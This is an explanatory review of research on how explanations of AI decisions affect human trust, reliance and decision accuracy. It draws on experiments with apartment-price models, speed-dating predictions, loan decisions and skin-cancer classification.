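# How explanations affect human trust in AI decisions, and what visual interpretation tools can do about it

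## Black boxes, explanations and how trust is measured

An explanation of an AI decision is an account of why the system gave its output. It can be a formula, a list of the inputs that mattered most, a picture with the important regions coloured in, or a few sentences of text. Developers use explanations to find faults in their systems, and companies use them to meet legal duties. But much of the research stems from a common belief that people reject accurate AI systems because they cannot see how those systems reach their answers. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues noted in *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (2021) that few experiments had tested this belief. Testing it requires defining "trust" carefully, because people use the word for several things that can change in opposite directions.

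### Black boxes and interpretable models

The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *AI4I 2020 Predictive Maintenance Dataset* (2020) contains 10,000 synthetic but realistic records for building a program that predicts whether a machine tool is about to fail. Each record gives the air temperature, process temperature, rotational speed, torque, minutes of tool wear and whether the process failed. Because the data are synthetic, the causes of failure are recorded. For instance, the process fails from poor heat dissipation when the two temperatures differ by less than 8.6 kelvin and the speed is below 1,380 revolutions per minute. It also fails when the power, which is torque times speed, falls below 3,500 watts or rises above 9,000.

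An interpretable model for this job could be a short list of rules like those. Suppose the temperatures differ by 8.2 kelvin and the tool turns at 1,350 revolutions per minute. The engineer can see that the model predicts a failure because both numbers are below their thresholds. They can check the temperatures with another thermometer, or object that a threshold is wrong for this machine. The rules are the whole computation, so the model needs no separate explanation.

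A neural network trained on the same records is a black box. Given the same readings, it might calculate a failure probability of 91%, but through thousands of multiplications that no engineer could follow to a reason. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, also counts any model that its owner keeps secret, so even a simple rule list would be a black box to a factory that rents it from a secretive vendor. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate the risk of re-arrest. It uses more than 130 factors, and she reports that three simple rules about age and past crimes predict equally well.

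Engineers explain the neural network by running a separate method on it afterwards, which produces a post hoc explanation. One common kind, feature attribution, scores each input by its share in the output, perhaps 40 points for the low speed, 35 for the small temperature difference and 6 for the torque. For an image, the same idea produces a heatmap that colours the regions that weighed most. These explanations can look as clear on screen as the rule list, but they come from a separate calculation and can be wrong about how the network produced its output. An explanation's faithfulness is the degree to which it reflects what drove the output.

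Rudin argues that a post hoc explanation can never match the black box perfectly, because if it did, nobody would need the black box. She also notes that an explanation can reproduce a model's predictions while using quite different inputs. This could happen with the machine data. The dataset's makers calculated speed from a fixed power, so low speed and high torque tend to occur together. An explanation based on torque could therefore match the network's predictions most of the time even if the network used speed, and an engineer who believed it would adjust the wrong thing.

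Her argument applies most strongly to explanations meant to stand in for a whole model. An explanation of one prediction can leave out nearly everything about the model and still name the right inputs for that prediction, so an imperfect explanation may still be useful. But the user usually cannot tell a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one. Faithfulness also means matching the model rather than the world, so if the network has learned a silly rule from its data, a faithful explanation will show that rule.

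Rudin also disputes that a model must be opaque to be accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and readable models helped the team find errors in the data and so predict better. This is good evidence about models that use tables of sensor readings. She grants that deep neural networks perform much better on images, so opaque models are hardest to avoid there, though she thinks developers can build some interpretability into the networks.

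### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Most research on the subject takes its vocabulary from a review of older kinds of automation, such as autopilots and process controllers. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, which is whether and how far the person follows the system. Trustworthiness is how well the system does the job. An engineer may trust the failure predictor and rely on it by stopping the line whenever it raises an alarm. Whether that is sensible depends on the predictor's trustworthiness, measured here by how many of the alarms are real.

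In Lee and See's account, trust is an attitude shaped by people's beliefs about a system. Trust influences whether they intend to use the system, and they act on that intention if circumstances allow. Their beliefs can rest on information about the system's performance (what it has done so far and how reliably), its process (how it works) and its purpose (what its designers built it for). An explanation mostly supplies information about process, while a track record supplies information about performance, and the two may not affect trust equally.

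Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See give examples of too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* kept trusting a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit. Besides being well calibrated on average, a person's trust should differ noticeably between a mediocre system and an excellent one, and between what one system does well and what it does badly. In the machine data, heat failures follow an exact rule, but tools wear out at a random moment between 200 and 240 minutes of use. A sensible engineer would therefore trust a heat warning more than a prediction of the minute a worn tool will break.

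Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Some researchers apply these terms to totals instead. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses "over-reliance" for agreeing with the AI more often than the AI is right. Counting case by case is more informative, because a person can agree with the AI exactly as often as it is right and still accept wrong answers and reject right ones.

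### Four measures

The simplest way to measure trust is to ask people about it. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of trust questionnaires, describes a 12-item Trust in Automation Scale and a three-item short form. Scores on both changed when researchers varied how trustworthy a system was, and the short form predicted people's intention to rely on the system. According to the review, however, a high or low score does not by itself show good judgement.

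The other common measures record behaviour. Agreement is the share of cases in which the person's final answer matches the AI's. It is easy to count, but Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that it does not distinguish reliance from shared opinion. An engineer who had already decided to stop the machine agrees with the alarm without relying on it. Agreement also does not determine accuracy. Schoeffer and colleagues give an example in which an AI is right in 7 cases out of 10 and a person agrees with it in 7 out of 10. The person's final accuracy can be anywhere from 40% to 100%, depending on which seven cases they agree on.

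To distinguish reliance from shared opinion, researchers have a person answer alone, see the AI's answer, and answer again, then count how often the person switches to the AI's answer. They can use only the cases of initial disagreement because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes, nobody can infer reliance when the person and the AI agreed from the start. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this two-step design in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. Outside the laboratory, however, people often see the AI's answer before they have formed their own, and Schoeffer and colleagues caution that committing to a first answer may anchor the second.

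For numerical estimates there is a finer measure, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (initial estimate − final estimate) / (initial estimate − AI estimate)

Suppose an engineer first estimates the chance of failure at 40%, the AI estimates 70%, and the engineer settles on 55%. The weight of advice is (40 − 55) / (40 − 70) = 0.5, which means the engineer moved halfway to the AI's estimate. A value of 0 means the person kept their first estimate, and 1 means they adopted the AI's. A value below 0 means they moved away from the AI's estimate, and a value above 1 means they went past it.

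The weight of advice is unreliable when the person's and the AI's estimates start close together. On a slider with five-point steps, a person who starts at 65% when the AI's estimate is 70% can only score 0 or 1, unless they move past the AI's estimate or away from it. Ahn and colleagues therefore excluded cases where the estimates started less than 15 points apart. They also call the weight of advice "behavioral trust", although in Lee and See's terms it measures reliance. When a study reports that trust rose, it is worth checking whether participants' feelings or their actions changed.

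Agreement, switching and weight of advice are limited because none of them depends on whether the AI was right. The engineer's move from 40% to 55% made the estimate better if the machine fails and worse if it keeps running, but the weight of advice is 0.5 either way. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that all three measures also fit poorly with chatbots, which may offer arguments for both options or no recommendation at all.

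### Why questionnaires and behaviour disagree

Lee and See write that trust guides reliance but does not completely determine it. An operator may trust a system but not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because using it takes more effort than it saves. People who are confident in their own skill may also ignore a system they trust, and a heavy workload may lead people to follow one they doubt. Questionnaires usually measure trust in the system as a whole, whereas people decide whether to rely on it case by case.

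In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), scores on a trust scale correlated only moderately with following the AI's recommendation (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation. Within each of the three experimental conditions, the correlation was negative, although in one it was too weak to mean much. This reversal is a reason not to rely on the pooled figure. One participant commented, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Distrust like this can change behaviour without leading to rejection, because checking may well end in agreement.

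People can also rely on AI that they say they distrust. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said they had little trust in AI, citing made-up facts and weak mathematics, yet they relied on it more than on human experts. The study attributes this to social factors, on which AI scored well. The interviews show that this pattern occurs, but not how common it is.

Part of the problem may be that the questionnaires combine different kinds of trust. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured several dimensions of trust in a conversational AI, and only trust in its competence predicted what people decided after talking to it. The effect was modest (a standardised coefficient of 0.209, against 0.479 for people's prior opinion). An explanation that made an AI seem more open or better intentioned could therefore raise a general trust score without changing decisions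 much.

### How more trust can mean worse decisions

In a hypothetical case, an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A user accepts or rejects each answer, and rejecting a wrong answer gives the right one. The designers then add an explanation to each of the same 100 answers. The user finds the explanations convincing, reports more trust, and accepts more of the answers.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
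|---|---|---|
| Accepts a right answer | 76 | 80 |
| Rejects a right answer (under-reliance) | 4 | 0 |
| Rejects a wrong answer | 12 | 2 |
| Accepts a wrong answer (over-reliance) | 8 | 18 |
| Agreements with the AI | 84 | 98 |
| Correct final decisions | 88 | 82 |

With the explanation, agreement rises by 14 and accuracy falls by 6. The user stops wrongly overruling the AI in four cases, but also stops correcting its mistakes in ten others. Without the explanation, the user and the AI together get eight more cases right than the AI alone, compared with only two more when the explanation is shown.

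Someone who agrees with an AI on 98 of 100 decisions, when the AI is wrong on 20, must accept at least 18 wrong answers, so the best possible score is 82. With 84 agreements, the best possible score is 96. Schoeffer and colleagues propose a measure of the quality of reliance that places a user between the worst and best scores possible at their level of agreement. When this user goes from 84 agreements to 98, the measure rises from 0.75 to a perfect 1, because both of the remaining rejections are correct. Even a careful measure of reliance can therefore mislead unless it is read alongside accuracy.

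More agreement can help, however, when a user cannot tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones and accepts or rejects them at random. Such a user can expect to be right about 70% of the time at 84% agreement and about 79% of the time at 98%. That rise in agreement gives this user about eight more correct decisions, whereas it gave the discerning user six fewer. On average, though, a user who chooses at random can never beat the AI's own 80%. Whether extra trust helps therefore depends a great deal on how good the user already was at catching the AI's mistakes.

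### The acceptance gap and the calibration gap

The claim that people reject black boxes is about an acceptance gap, which is the difference in how readily people accept an opaque AI and an explained AI of equal accuracy. In the invented case, the gap is 14 agreements in 100. To measure it, an experimenter has to give both groups the same predictions and vary only the explanation. If the explained system is also more accurate, people might accept it more often because of its accuracy.

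The calibration gap is the difference between how much people trust an AI and how much it deserves their trust. It can exist with or without an explanation. To measure it, researchers need cases with known answers, so they can check whether people trust and rely on the AI more when it is right. In the invented case, the explanation closed the acceptance gap but made calibration worse. The user accepted 8 of the AI's 20 wrong answers before the explanation and 18 after it.

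## Do people accept an equally accurate AI less when they cannot see its reasoning?

To test fairly whether hiding an AI's reasoning makes people accept it less, researchers need to show everyone the same predictions and randomly choose who also sees the reasoning. They also need to record whether people follow the predictions, because people may ask for explanations but act the same without them.

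Much of the evidence does not test this question directly. In surveys, people say how much they value explanations but get no predictions to accept or reject. Some experiments compare an AI with a human adviser, and the two differ in many ways besides whether people can see the reasoning. Two sets of experiments, on apartment prices and on speed dating, come much closer to a direct test, and they found a smaller gap in acceptance than the surveys would suggest.

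### What people say they want

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. In one study, 170 people read about twenty real uses of AI and rated from 1 to 5 how important it was for each AI to be explainable, "even if it performs accurately". The median rating was 5 for reviewing parole cases and 2 for organising photographs. Across all uses it was 4, whether the AI made the decision or only recommended one to a human.

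Two further samples, which matched the American and British populations by age, race and gender, gave averages of 3.70 and 3.68. In both countries, people rated explainability about 1.5 points more important for high-stakes uses than for low-stakes ones. But parole differs from photographs in more than its stakes, so Nussberger and colleagues also wrote several versions of the same five uses, such as allocating vaccines and choosing whom to hire. Raising the stakes added 0.85 points to the rating, and making the resource scarce added 0.49.

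People wanted explanations from both more and less accurate AIs. When 261 Americans considered AIs that were right 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, their average rating of how much they wanted an explanation was at least 3.72 at every level, though it fell slightly as accuracy rose.

Nussberger and colleagues used a slider to measure how much accuracy people would give up for explainability. The slider ran from an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" to one that was "completely explainable" but "not at all accurate". The midpoint scored 0, a preference for accuracy scored negative, and a preference for explainability scored positive. On average, people preferred accuracy. The mean score was −0.36 among 112 people, with a 95% confidence interval (a range of values that fit the data reasonably well) of −0.41 to −0.30. In a representative sample of 1,344 Americans,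 it was −0.32 (−0.36 to −0.29).

On average, people preferred accuracy, but only mildly. Based on the test statistics, both averages were about a quarter of a standard deviation (the typical spread of the answers) from the midpoint, so a good many people probably chose the explainable side. The confidence intervals are narrower than they should be, because the calculation treats each person's answers (twenty in the smaller study, five in the larger) as if they came from different people.

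People favoured accuracy over explainability more strongly when the stakes were high, which is also when they rated explainability most important. These answers are compatible, because someone facing a serious medical decision may want more of both and still want accuracy most.

The slider may have favoured accuracy, since an AI that is "not at all accurate" is useless however clearly it explains itself. Nussberger and colleagues add that they defined accuracy in terms of mistakes, which may have made it seem more valuable. Participants also never had a prediction to accept or reject, which is a bigger limitation for the acceptance gap because people can want explanations and still follow an opaque AI as readily as an explained one.

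### When people look for explanations and when they avoid them

Whether people want an explanation seems to depend partly on whether the system did what they expected. Penn State's *To explain or not?* describes a 2026 study, led by Yuan Sun, in which 227 single Americans answered questions on a dating site invented by the researchers. They were told that the site normally found five "Top Picks" for each user, then saw five, two or ten. People who got five trusted the system without an explanation. A simple explanation raised trust among people who got ten, but those who got two needed a more detailed one.

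The study had only about 25 people in each of its nine conditions, so some of the differences could easily be due to chance. The site was also fictitious, so participants could count their matches but couldn't find out whether the matches were good. If the pattern is real, the acceptance gap could be close to zero while a system behaves normally and grow when its results disappoint users.

People may also prefer not to see an explanation. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender and decided on real $10,000 loans. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) gives the number of participants as 2,512. They reviewed pairs of unemployed borrowers. In each pair, the AI put one borrower's chance of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could follow the AI and fund only the safer borrower,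 or override it and fund both.

*Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that in a study involving loans, about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation. Some participants received a fixed bonus, while others earned one only if the loan was repaid. Those whose bonus depended on repayment were more eager to see the scores but avoided explanations more often, by 8.8 percentage points according to Altiorem's summary, *Preference for explainable AI*.

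That difference almost disappeared when Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with an arbitrary detail. Chan planned to use odd and even phone numbers, according to the study's registration, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025). The participants therefore seem to have avoided finding out that a profitable recommendation was also discriminatory, rather than avoiding extra information in general.

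Their suspicion was reasonable. When an explanation revealed that race and gender had raised a borrower's risk score, participants became 7.4 percentage points more likely to divide the loans equally, against the AI's advice. The prediction was the same with or without the explanation, so people accepted the AI less once they could see its reasoning. Contrary to what most people assume, an explanation can therefore lower acceptance if it reveals something objectionable.

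In a second experiment, Chan (2025) measured what people would pay for an explanation. Chan's registration for *Value of AI Explanations* planned to separate curiosity, a sense of control and practical usefulness as reasons for paying. Participants saw a loan that an AI had labelled high risk, perhaps because the applicant had not worked for two years. They could pay to learn whether the employment gap was the reason. They then learned, for free, that the applicant had spent those two years earning a professional certificate.

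This news makes the explanation more useful. If the AI had marked the applicant down for the gap, the participant would now know to disregard the label. But people offered 25.6% less for the explanation. They offered more only when Chan guided them through the logic, and then the increase was 23.7%. What people will pay is a poor guide to how much an explanation would help them, and probably also to whether they would reject an AI that came without one.

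### An AI that people passed over for a human

A well-known study, *Making sense of recommendations* (Yeomans, Shah and colleagues, 2019), compared humans with recommender systems, which are programs that predict what a person will like. The article *It's No Joke* mentions 33 jokes and 75 pairs of people, including spouses and close friends. The programs predicted which jokes a person would find funny better than strangers, friends or family did. People were still averse to relying on the programs, partly because they believed that a human's way of choosing jokes was easier to understand. Yeomans and colleagues conclude that a recommender system must be both accurate and understood.

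This is evidence that people will pass over a more accurate adviser, but it compares a machine with a human, not an opaque machine with an explained one. A friend differs from a program in many ways besides being easier to understand. People may enjoy a friend's recommendation for its own sake, or believe that no machine can have a sense of humour, and they might feel the same about a program that explained every choice. Opacity may explain some of the aversion, but we can't tell how much from this comparison.

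### Apartment prices with the formula shown or hidden

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, kept the AI's predictions the same and varied whether people could see how it made them. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated what apartments in one New York neighbourhood had sold for, most of them with help from a model. The model was a simple formula that added a fixed amount for each bathroom, each square foot and so on. Some participants could see these amounts (a "clear" model), while others saw only a box with arrows showing which features went into it.

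The researchers also varied whether the formula used two features or eight. They adjusted the two formulas to give the same rounded prices for nearly all apartments, and every participant could see all eight features of each apartment.

In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments. Each time, they saw the model's estimate, made their own and then learned the real price. They then estimated twelve more without learning the prices. People who saw the clear two-feature formula were much better at predicting the model's estimates. But on ordinary apartments they followed them no more closely than people with an eight-feature black box did (p = 0.5, where values below 0.05 conventionally count as evidence of a difference). A repeat with prices scaled down to typical American levels gave the same result (p = 0.63). In both experiments, participants would have been more accurate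 on the ordinary apartments if they had copied the model.

The third experiment measured weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their initial estimate toward the AI's, as a share of the distance between the two. The average was between 0.55 and 0.64 in every group, and the planned comparison again showed no significant difference (p = 0.205). However, that comparison was between a clear model with two features and a black box with eight, so it can't separate the effect of transparency from the effect of the number of features.

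The two versions of the two-feature model offer a better comparison for the acceptance gap because they differed only in whether people could see the formula. The average weight of advice was 0.64 for the clear version and 0.55 for the black box, so a person who started $100,000 away from the model's estimate would move about $9,000 further towards it when the formula was visible. Final estimates were also about $19,000 closer to the model's, on average, when people could see the formula.

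This difference may be partly luck, because it is the largest among the four groups. Another reason for caution is that people who could see the eight-feature formula followed the model less closely than everyone else in the first two experiments, but had the joint highest weight of advice in the third. However, these experiments could easily have missed a small gap. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues planned the first one to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, about 4% of the average price.

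In the first experiment, people with the clear two-feature model rated their confidence in its estimates 0.25 points higher on a five-point scale than people with the eight-feature black box did, but they followed the model no more closely. In the repeat, the difference in confidence was too small to distinguish from zero.

The third experiment also included a group that saw the eight-feature black box labelled "Human Expert". They followed it no more closely than other participants followed the same black box labelled "Model". The preference for humans that people showed with jokes did not appear here, perhaps because apartment prices are a less personal matter.

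### Accepting the mistakes of a visible formula

Seeing the formula did change behaviour when the model made a large mistake. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, so it greatly overpriced small apartments with several bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues therefore invented a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which both formulas priced at about $1.5 million. They expected people who could see the formula to be better at noticing the mistake.

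Instead, in the first two experiments, people with a clear model stayed closer to the inflated price than people with a black box. In the first experiment, those who saw the clear two-feature formula estimated $1.48 million on average, so they barely corrected the model's price. The study also included a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which the two-feature formula overpriced by $541,000. People with a clear model made larger errors on this apartment than people with a black box, and people with no model made smaller errors than both groups.

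Seeing the formula made no such difference in the third experiment, where participants had estimated all the apartments themselves before they saw the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that in the earlier experiments the details of the formula had distracted people from the strange layout. They tested this in a fourth experiment, in which 800 people used the two-feature model and half of them saw a warning whenever an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who could see the formula again corrected the model less than those who could not, but with it, both groups corrected the model about equally well.

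This last experiment varied only the visibility of the formula and the warning, so it is the cleanest test of the four. People accepted more prices when they could see the formula, but the extra prices they accepted were ones they should have rejected.

The participants were members of the public, and the model was simpler than most modern AI. People in the black-box groups also knew which features the model used, so it was not completely opaque to them.

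### Speed dating with an explanation or a track record

Ahn and colleagues used a real black-box model, which combined many decision trees and was right about 79% of the time. They ran the same experiment twice, with 800 people and then with 711. Participants estimated how likely two people who had met at a speed-dating event were to want a second date. They first judged twelve couples without the AI's help, including two for practice, and then saw the AI's estimate for each couple and could revise their own.

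Some participants saw only the AI's estimate. Others also saw a bar chart of the factors that mattered most, either across all couples or for the couple in question. Some people in each group also received outcome feedback. After each revised answer, they learned whether the couple had gone on a second date, so they could gauge how often the AI was right.

The table gives the effects on weight of advice in standard deviations. Each estimate is the midpoint of its 95% confidence interval.

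| Addition to the AI's estimate | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Chart of factors across all couples | 0.15 (0.009 to 0.289) | 0.09 (−0.078 to 0.257) |
| Chart of factors for this couple | 0.13 (−0.004 to 0.273) | 0.14 (−0.030 to 0.304) |
| Outcome feedback | 0.30 (0.163 to 0.443) | 0.27 (0.103 to 0.439) |

Feedback had two to three times the effect of a chart. Only one of the four intervals for charts excludes zero, and only barely. Ahn and colleagues reasonably conclude that explanations brought no robust improvement in trust, but the charts may still have had a small real effect, since all four estimates are positive and of similar size.

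The result also depends on the limit Ahn and colleagues used to exclude cases. They excluded cases below 15 points, although they had originally planned to set the limit at 5. When they rechecked the pooled data with limits of 5, 10 and 20 points, the estimates for both charts stayed positive, but the interval included zero in three of the six checks.

In the raw counts, people who received no feedback left their own estimate unchanged in 22% of cases when they saw no chart and 17% when they saw either chart. Among people who did receive feedback, the figures were 20% without a chart and 20% and 19% with one. Explanations may therefore matter more to people who have no track record to go on, but the statistical test for such a pattern found no evidence of it.

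Feedback could also reduce reliance on the AI. After following the AI had made their answer worse, people with feedback relied on it less for the next couple of answers, even though it was still more accurate than they were on average. People without feedback showed no such drop, because they did not know that the AI had made their answer worse.

Neither chart had a detectable effect on the accuracy of people's final estimates. Feedback improved accuracy in the first experiment, but in the second the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. In all six groups, average errors fell by 15% to 22% after people saw the AI's estimate, so most of the benefit came from the estimate itself.

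At the end of the experiment, Ahn and colleagues asked everyone whether the AI had been easy to understand. The average answer was above 4 on a five-point scale in almost every group, including those that saw no explanation. People who saw only a percentage may never have seen the AI as a black box. If so, the experiment is a good test of the effect of adding a chart to a prediction, but a weaker test of how people react when they are bothered by not seeing an AI's reasoning.

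### What 90 pooled studies add

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found an average correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust, with an interval of 0.174 to 0.218. A correlation of that size accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust.

Results vary widely around this average. Atf and Lewis estimate that about 78% of the variation reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. Their figures imply that the true correlation in a new study could plausibly be from about zero to nearly 0.4. This spread is unsurprising because their analysis combined interactive dashboards, written explanations and charts, as well as several ways of measuring trust.

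Some of the reporting is hard to follow. Atf and Lewis meant to exclude qualitative studies that lacked statistics, but they count 30 studies that measured trust through interviews and observation, and it is unclear how these produced correlations. Later in the paper, they give the main result as 0.194, with a different interval and a test statistic of 7.68 instead of 17.126. A statistic of 7.68 would imply an interval more than twice as wide as the one they print beside it. They also call the same correlation moderate in some places and weak in others.

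Even without these problems, a correlation would not measure the acceptance gap. People who already trust an AI may rate it as easier to understand, and a well-made product may be rated highly for both trust and clarity. In an experiment with two equal groups, a correlation of 0.196 would correspond to a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, which is above every interval that Ahn and colleagues found for explanations. The mismatch may arise because most of the pooled studies used questionnaires, whereas Ahn and colleagues measured behaviour. It may also mean that the correlation overstates the effect of explanations.

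### The size of the gap

People say explanations matter to them, rating their importance at about 3.7 out of 5. But when people rated their confidence in models that made the same predictions, the transparent model scored a quarter of a point higher in one experiment and had no detectable advantage in the next. The confidence ratings are more relevant because they concern an AI that people had used.

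For ordinary predictions, the gap in behaviour is probably between zero and a tenth of the distance from a person's own estimate to the AI's. In the speed-dating data, people disregarded an unexplained AI in about five more cases per 100 than an explained one, and this gap vanished when they could see how the AI had performed. The gap can also reverse, as it did when an explanation exposed discrimination. Brown reports in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* that people may be more inclined to question an algorithm when they can see how it works.

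People in these experiments did not reject the black boxes outright. When the two-feature formula was hidden, they still moved their estimates of an apartment's price more than halfway to the model's. When they had neither a chart nor feedback, they revised their answers in 78% of the speed-dating cases.

However, these participants were online volunteers doing short tasks, and they had no choice about seeing the AI's prediction. This design cannot detect whether people would refuse to use an opaque model, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues point out that they did not study whether people adopt one. A manager who has to decide whether to buy a system, and who will answer for its mistakes, might refuse one that is opaque.

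## Why an explanation changes trust

Whether people choose to use an AI seems to depend partly on how well they feel they understand it, and an explanation can strengthen that feeling. Users may also compare the AI's reason with what they know, feel reassured by getting any reason at all, or decide that the procedure was fair. To tell whether an explanation can calibrate trust, we need to know which of these responses change when the AI is wrong.

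### Feeling that one understands

People tend to think they understand how things work better than they do, which Rozenblit and Keil (2002) called the illusion of explanatory depth. In their study, as described in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after they had tried to explain. They overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

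One possible cause, according to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024), is that people mistake knowing how to use a device for knowing how it works. For example, someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works may only want to know how to connect a phone to it.

Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, found that people have this illusion about doctors. They ran five experiments with 2,699 people and a sixth study with online advertisements. In the first experiment, participants rated how well they understood how a doctor or an algorithm examines skin scans for cancer, wrote out the steps, and then rated themselves again. In figures the team presented before publication, the average rating fell from 5.08 to 4.52 out of 7 for the doctor and from 3.99 to 3.83 for the algorithm, which reduced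 the gap between the two by more than a third. Medical AI seems like a black box partly because people overestimate how well they understand a doctor's decisions.

In two later experiments, some participants saw a simple diagram of how the doctor or the algorithm reaches a diagnosis. One diagram showed an algorithm comparing a photo of a mole with libraries of harmless and cancerous moles. In one experiment, the diagram raised people's rated understanding of the algorithm from 4.20 to 5.71. Their willingness to use it rose from 4.61 to 5.31, almost exactly the figure for a doctor. In the other experiment, willingness rose from 4.66 to 5.49, which closed about half the gap with doctors.

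These effects look larger than the effects on behaviour in the speed-dating experiments, but they concern what people said they would do with an AI they had never tried. People who saw a diagram rated their understanding before and after seeing it, so some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

Cadario and colleagues advertised a real skin cancer app on Google, which displayed the ads 14,013 times. When the headline said that the app checks a mole's shape, size and colour, 6.36% of displays led to a click, compared with 3.29% without those words. This is good evidence that a few words about the process attract interest, but a click doesn't show that someone would rely on the app's diagnosis.

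The feeling of understanding does not depend on whether the AI is right. The diagram would look the same if the algorithm missed half of all cancers, and it does not show which diagnoses are wrong. People can also feel they understand an AI better than they do. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) summarises a study by Chromik and colleagues in which people, especially non-experts, overrated their understanding of an AI after seeing explanations of single predictions, then lowered their ratings after a test. A factory worker with the same false confidence might troubleshoot a machine too boldly.

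### Checking the reason

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) wrote two kinds of message for a program that teaches chess, described in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*. One, "This move is the most advantageous", tells the player nothing new. The other, "This forks the king and rook with your pawn", means that the pawn attacks both pieces at once. The player can check this on the board, and if it's false, they have a good reason to doubt the move.

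A user who checks an explanation can therefore catch the AI's mistakes, but checking is harder outside chess. The user has to know whether the stated fact is true of the case and whether it supports the conclusion, and the second usually takes expertise to judge.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 members of the public to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photos, 10 of which the AI classified correctly. Some participants saw only the AI's prediction and confidence, while others also saw a heatmap, similar images or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. In one case, the AI misclassified a harmless mole as melanoma, and the written explanation was that the mole's two halves did not match. Anyone could see that this was true, but people without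 medical training may not know that harmless moles can also be irregular.

The AI's prediction alone raised people's accuracy by 8.6 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered their accuracy by 14.6 points when the AI was wrong. Adding a written explanation increased these effects to 13.4 and 21.1 points. With the explanation, people followed the AI more in both cases. If they had been checking the reasons successfully, the explanation should have reduced the harm from wrong predictions. In Zewe's account of the study, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing, though these give readers less to check.

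Xu and colleagues also gave 153 primary care doctors the harder task of naming the skin disease themselves. Wrong AI predictions barely changed the doctors' accuracy. Xu told Zewe that a doctor already has a diagnosis in mind and compares the AI's answer with their training, while a non-expert may use the explanation to form an opinion.

This is plausible, but the doctors' result is weaker evidence for it than it seems. Without the AI, their first-choice diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time, so there were few correct answers for wrong advice to change. The researchers also gave the task to 320 medical students, and more of the students than of the doctors were right only when the AI was right. However, that group would also include students who ignored the AI's wrong answer and gave a different wrong answer.

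The written explanations did not detectably improve the doctors' accuracy over the prediction alone, but they helped doctors judge whether their own answers were right. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.494 with a written explanation and 0.084 without any AI.

Even an expert usually cannot check whether the stated reason led to the output. In this study, GPT-4V wrote reasons for predictions that a different model had made, so a doctor could find a reason medically sound and still learn little about how that model reached the diagnosis. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed et al., 2026) argues that experts should instead test an AI's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. Such testing gives users a track record, which had a larger effect than charts in the speed-dating experiments.

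Experts may also treat an explanation as confirmation. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), people trained in reading sleep recordings used an AI to find brief awakenings. Their trust in the AI averaged 7.3 without explanations and 8.8 with them, slightly above the 8.4 for their own manual scoring. One participant commented, "Explanations were the confirmation for me". The researchers concluded that one participant, who performed poorly, had trusted the AI too much.

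### Reassurance without information

An explanation may raise trust even if it gives no real reason. In an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library copier. When the researcher had only a few pages to copy, 60% agreed to a plain request, 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% agreed when the researcher gave the uninformative reason "because I have to make copies".

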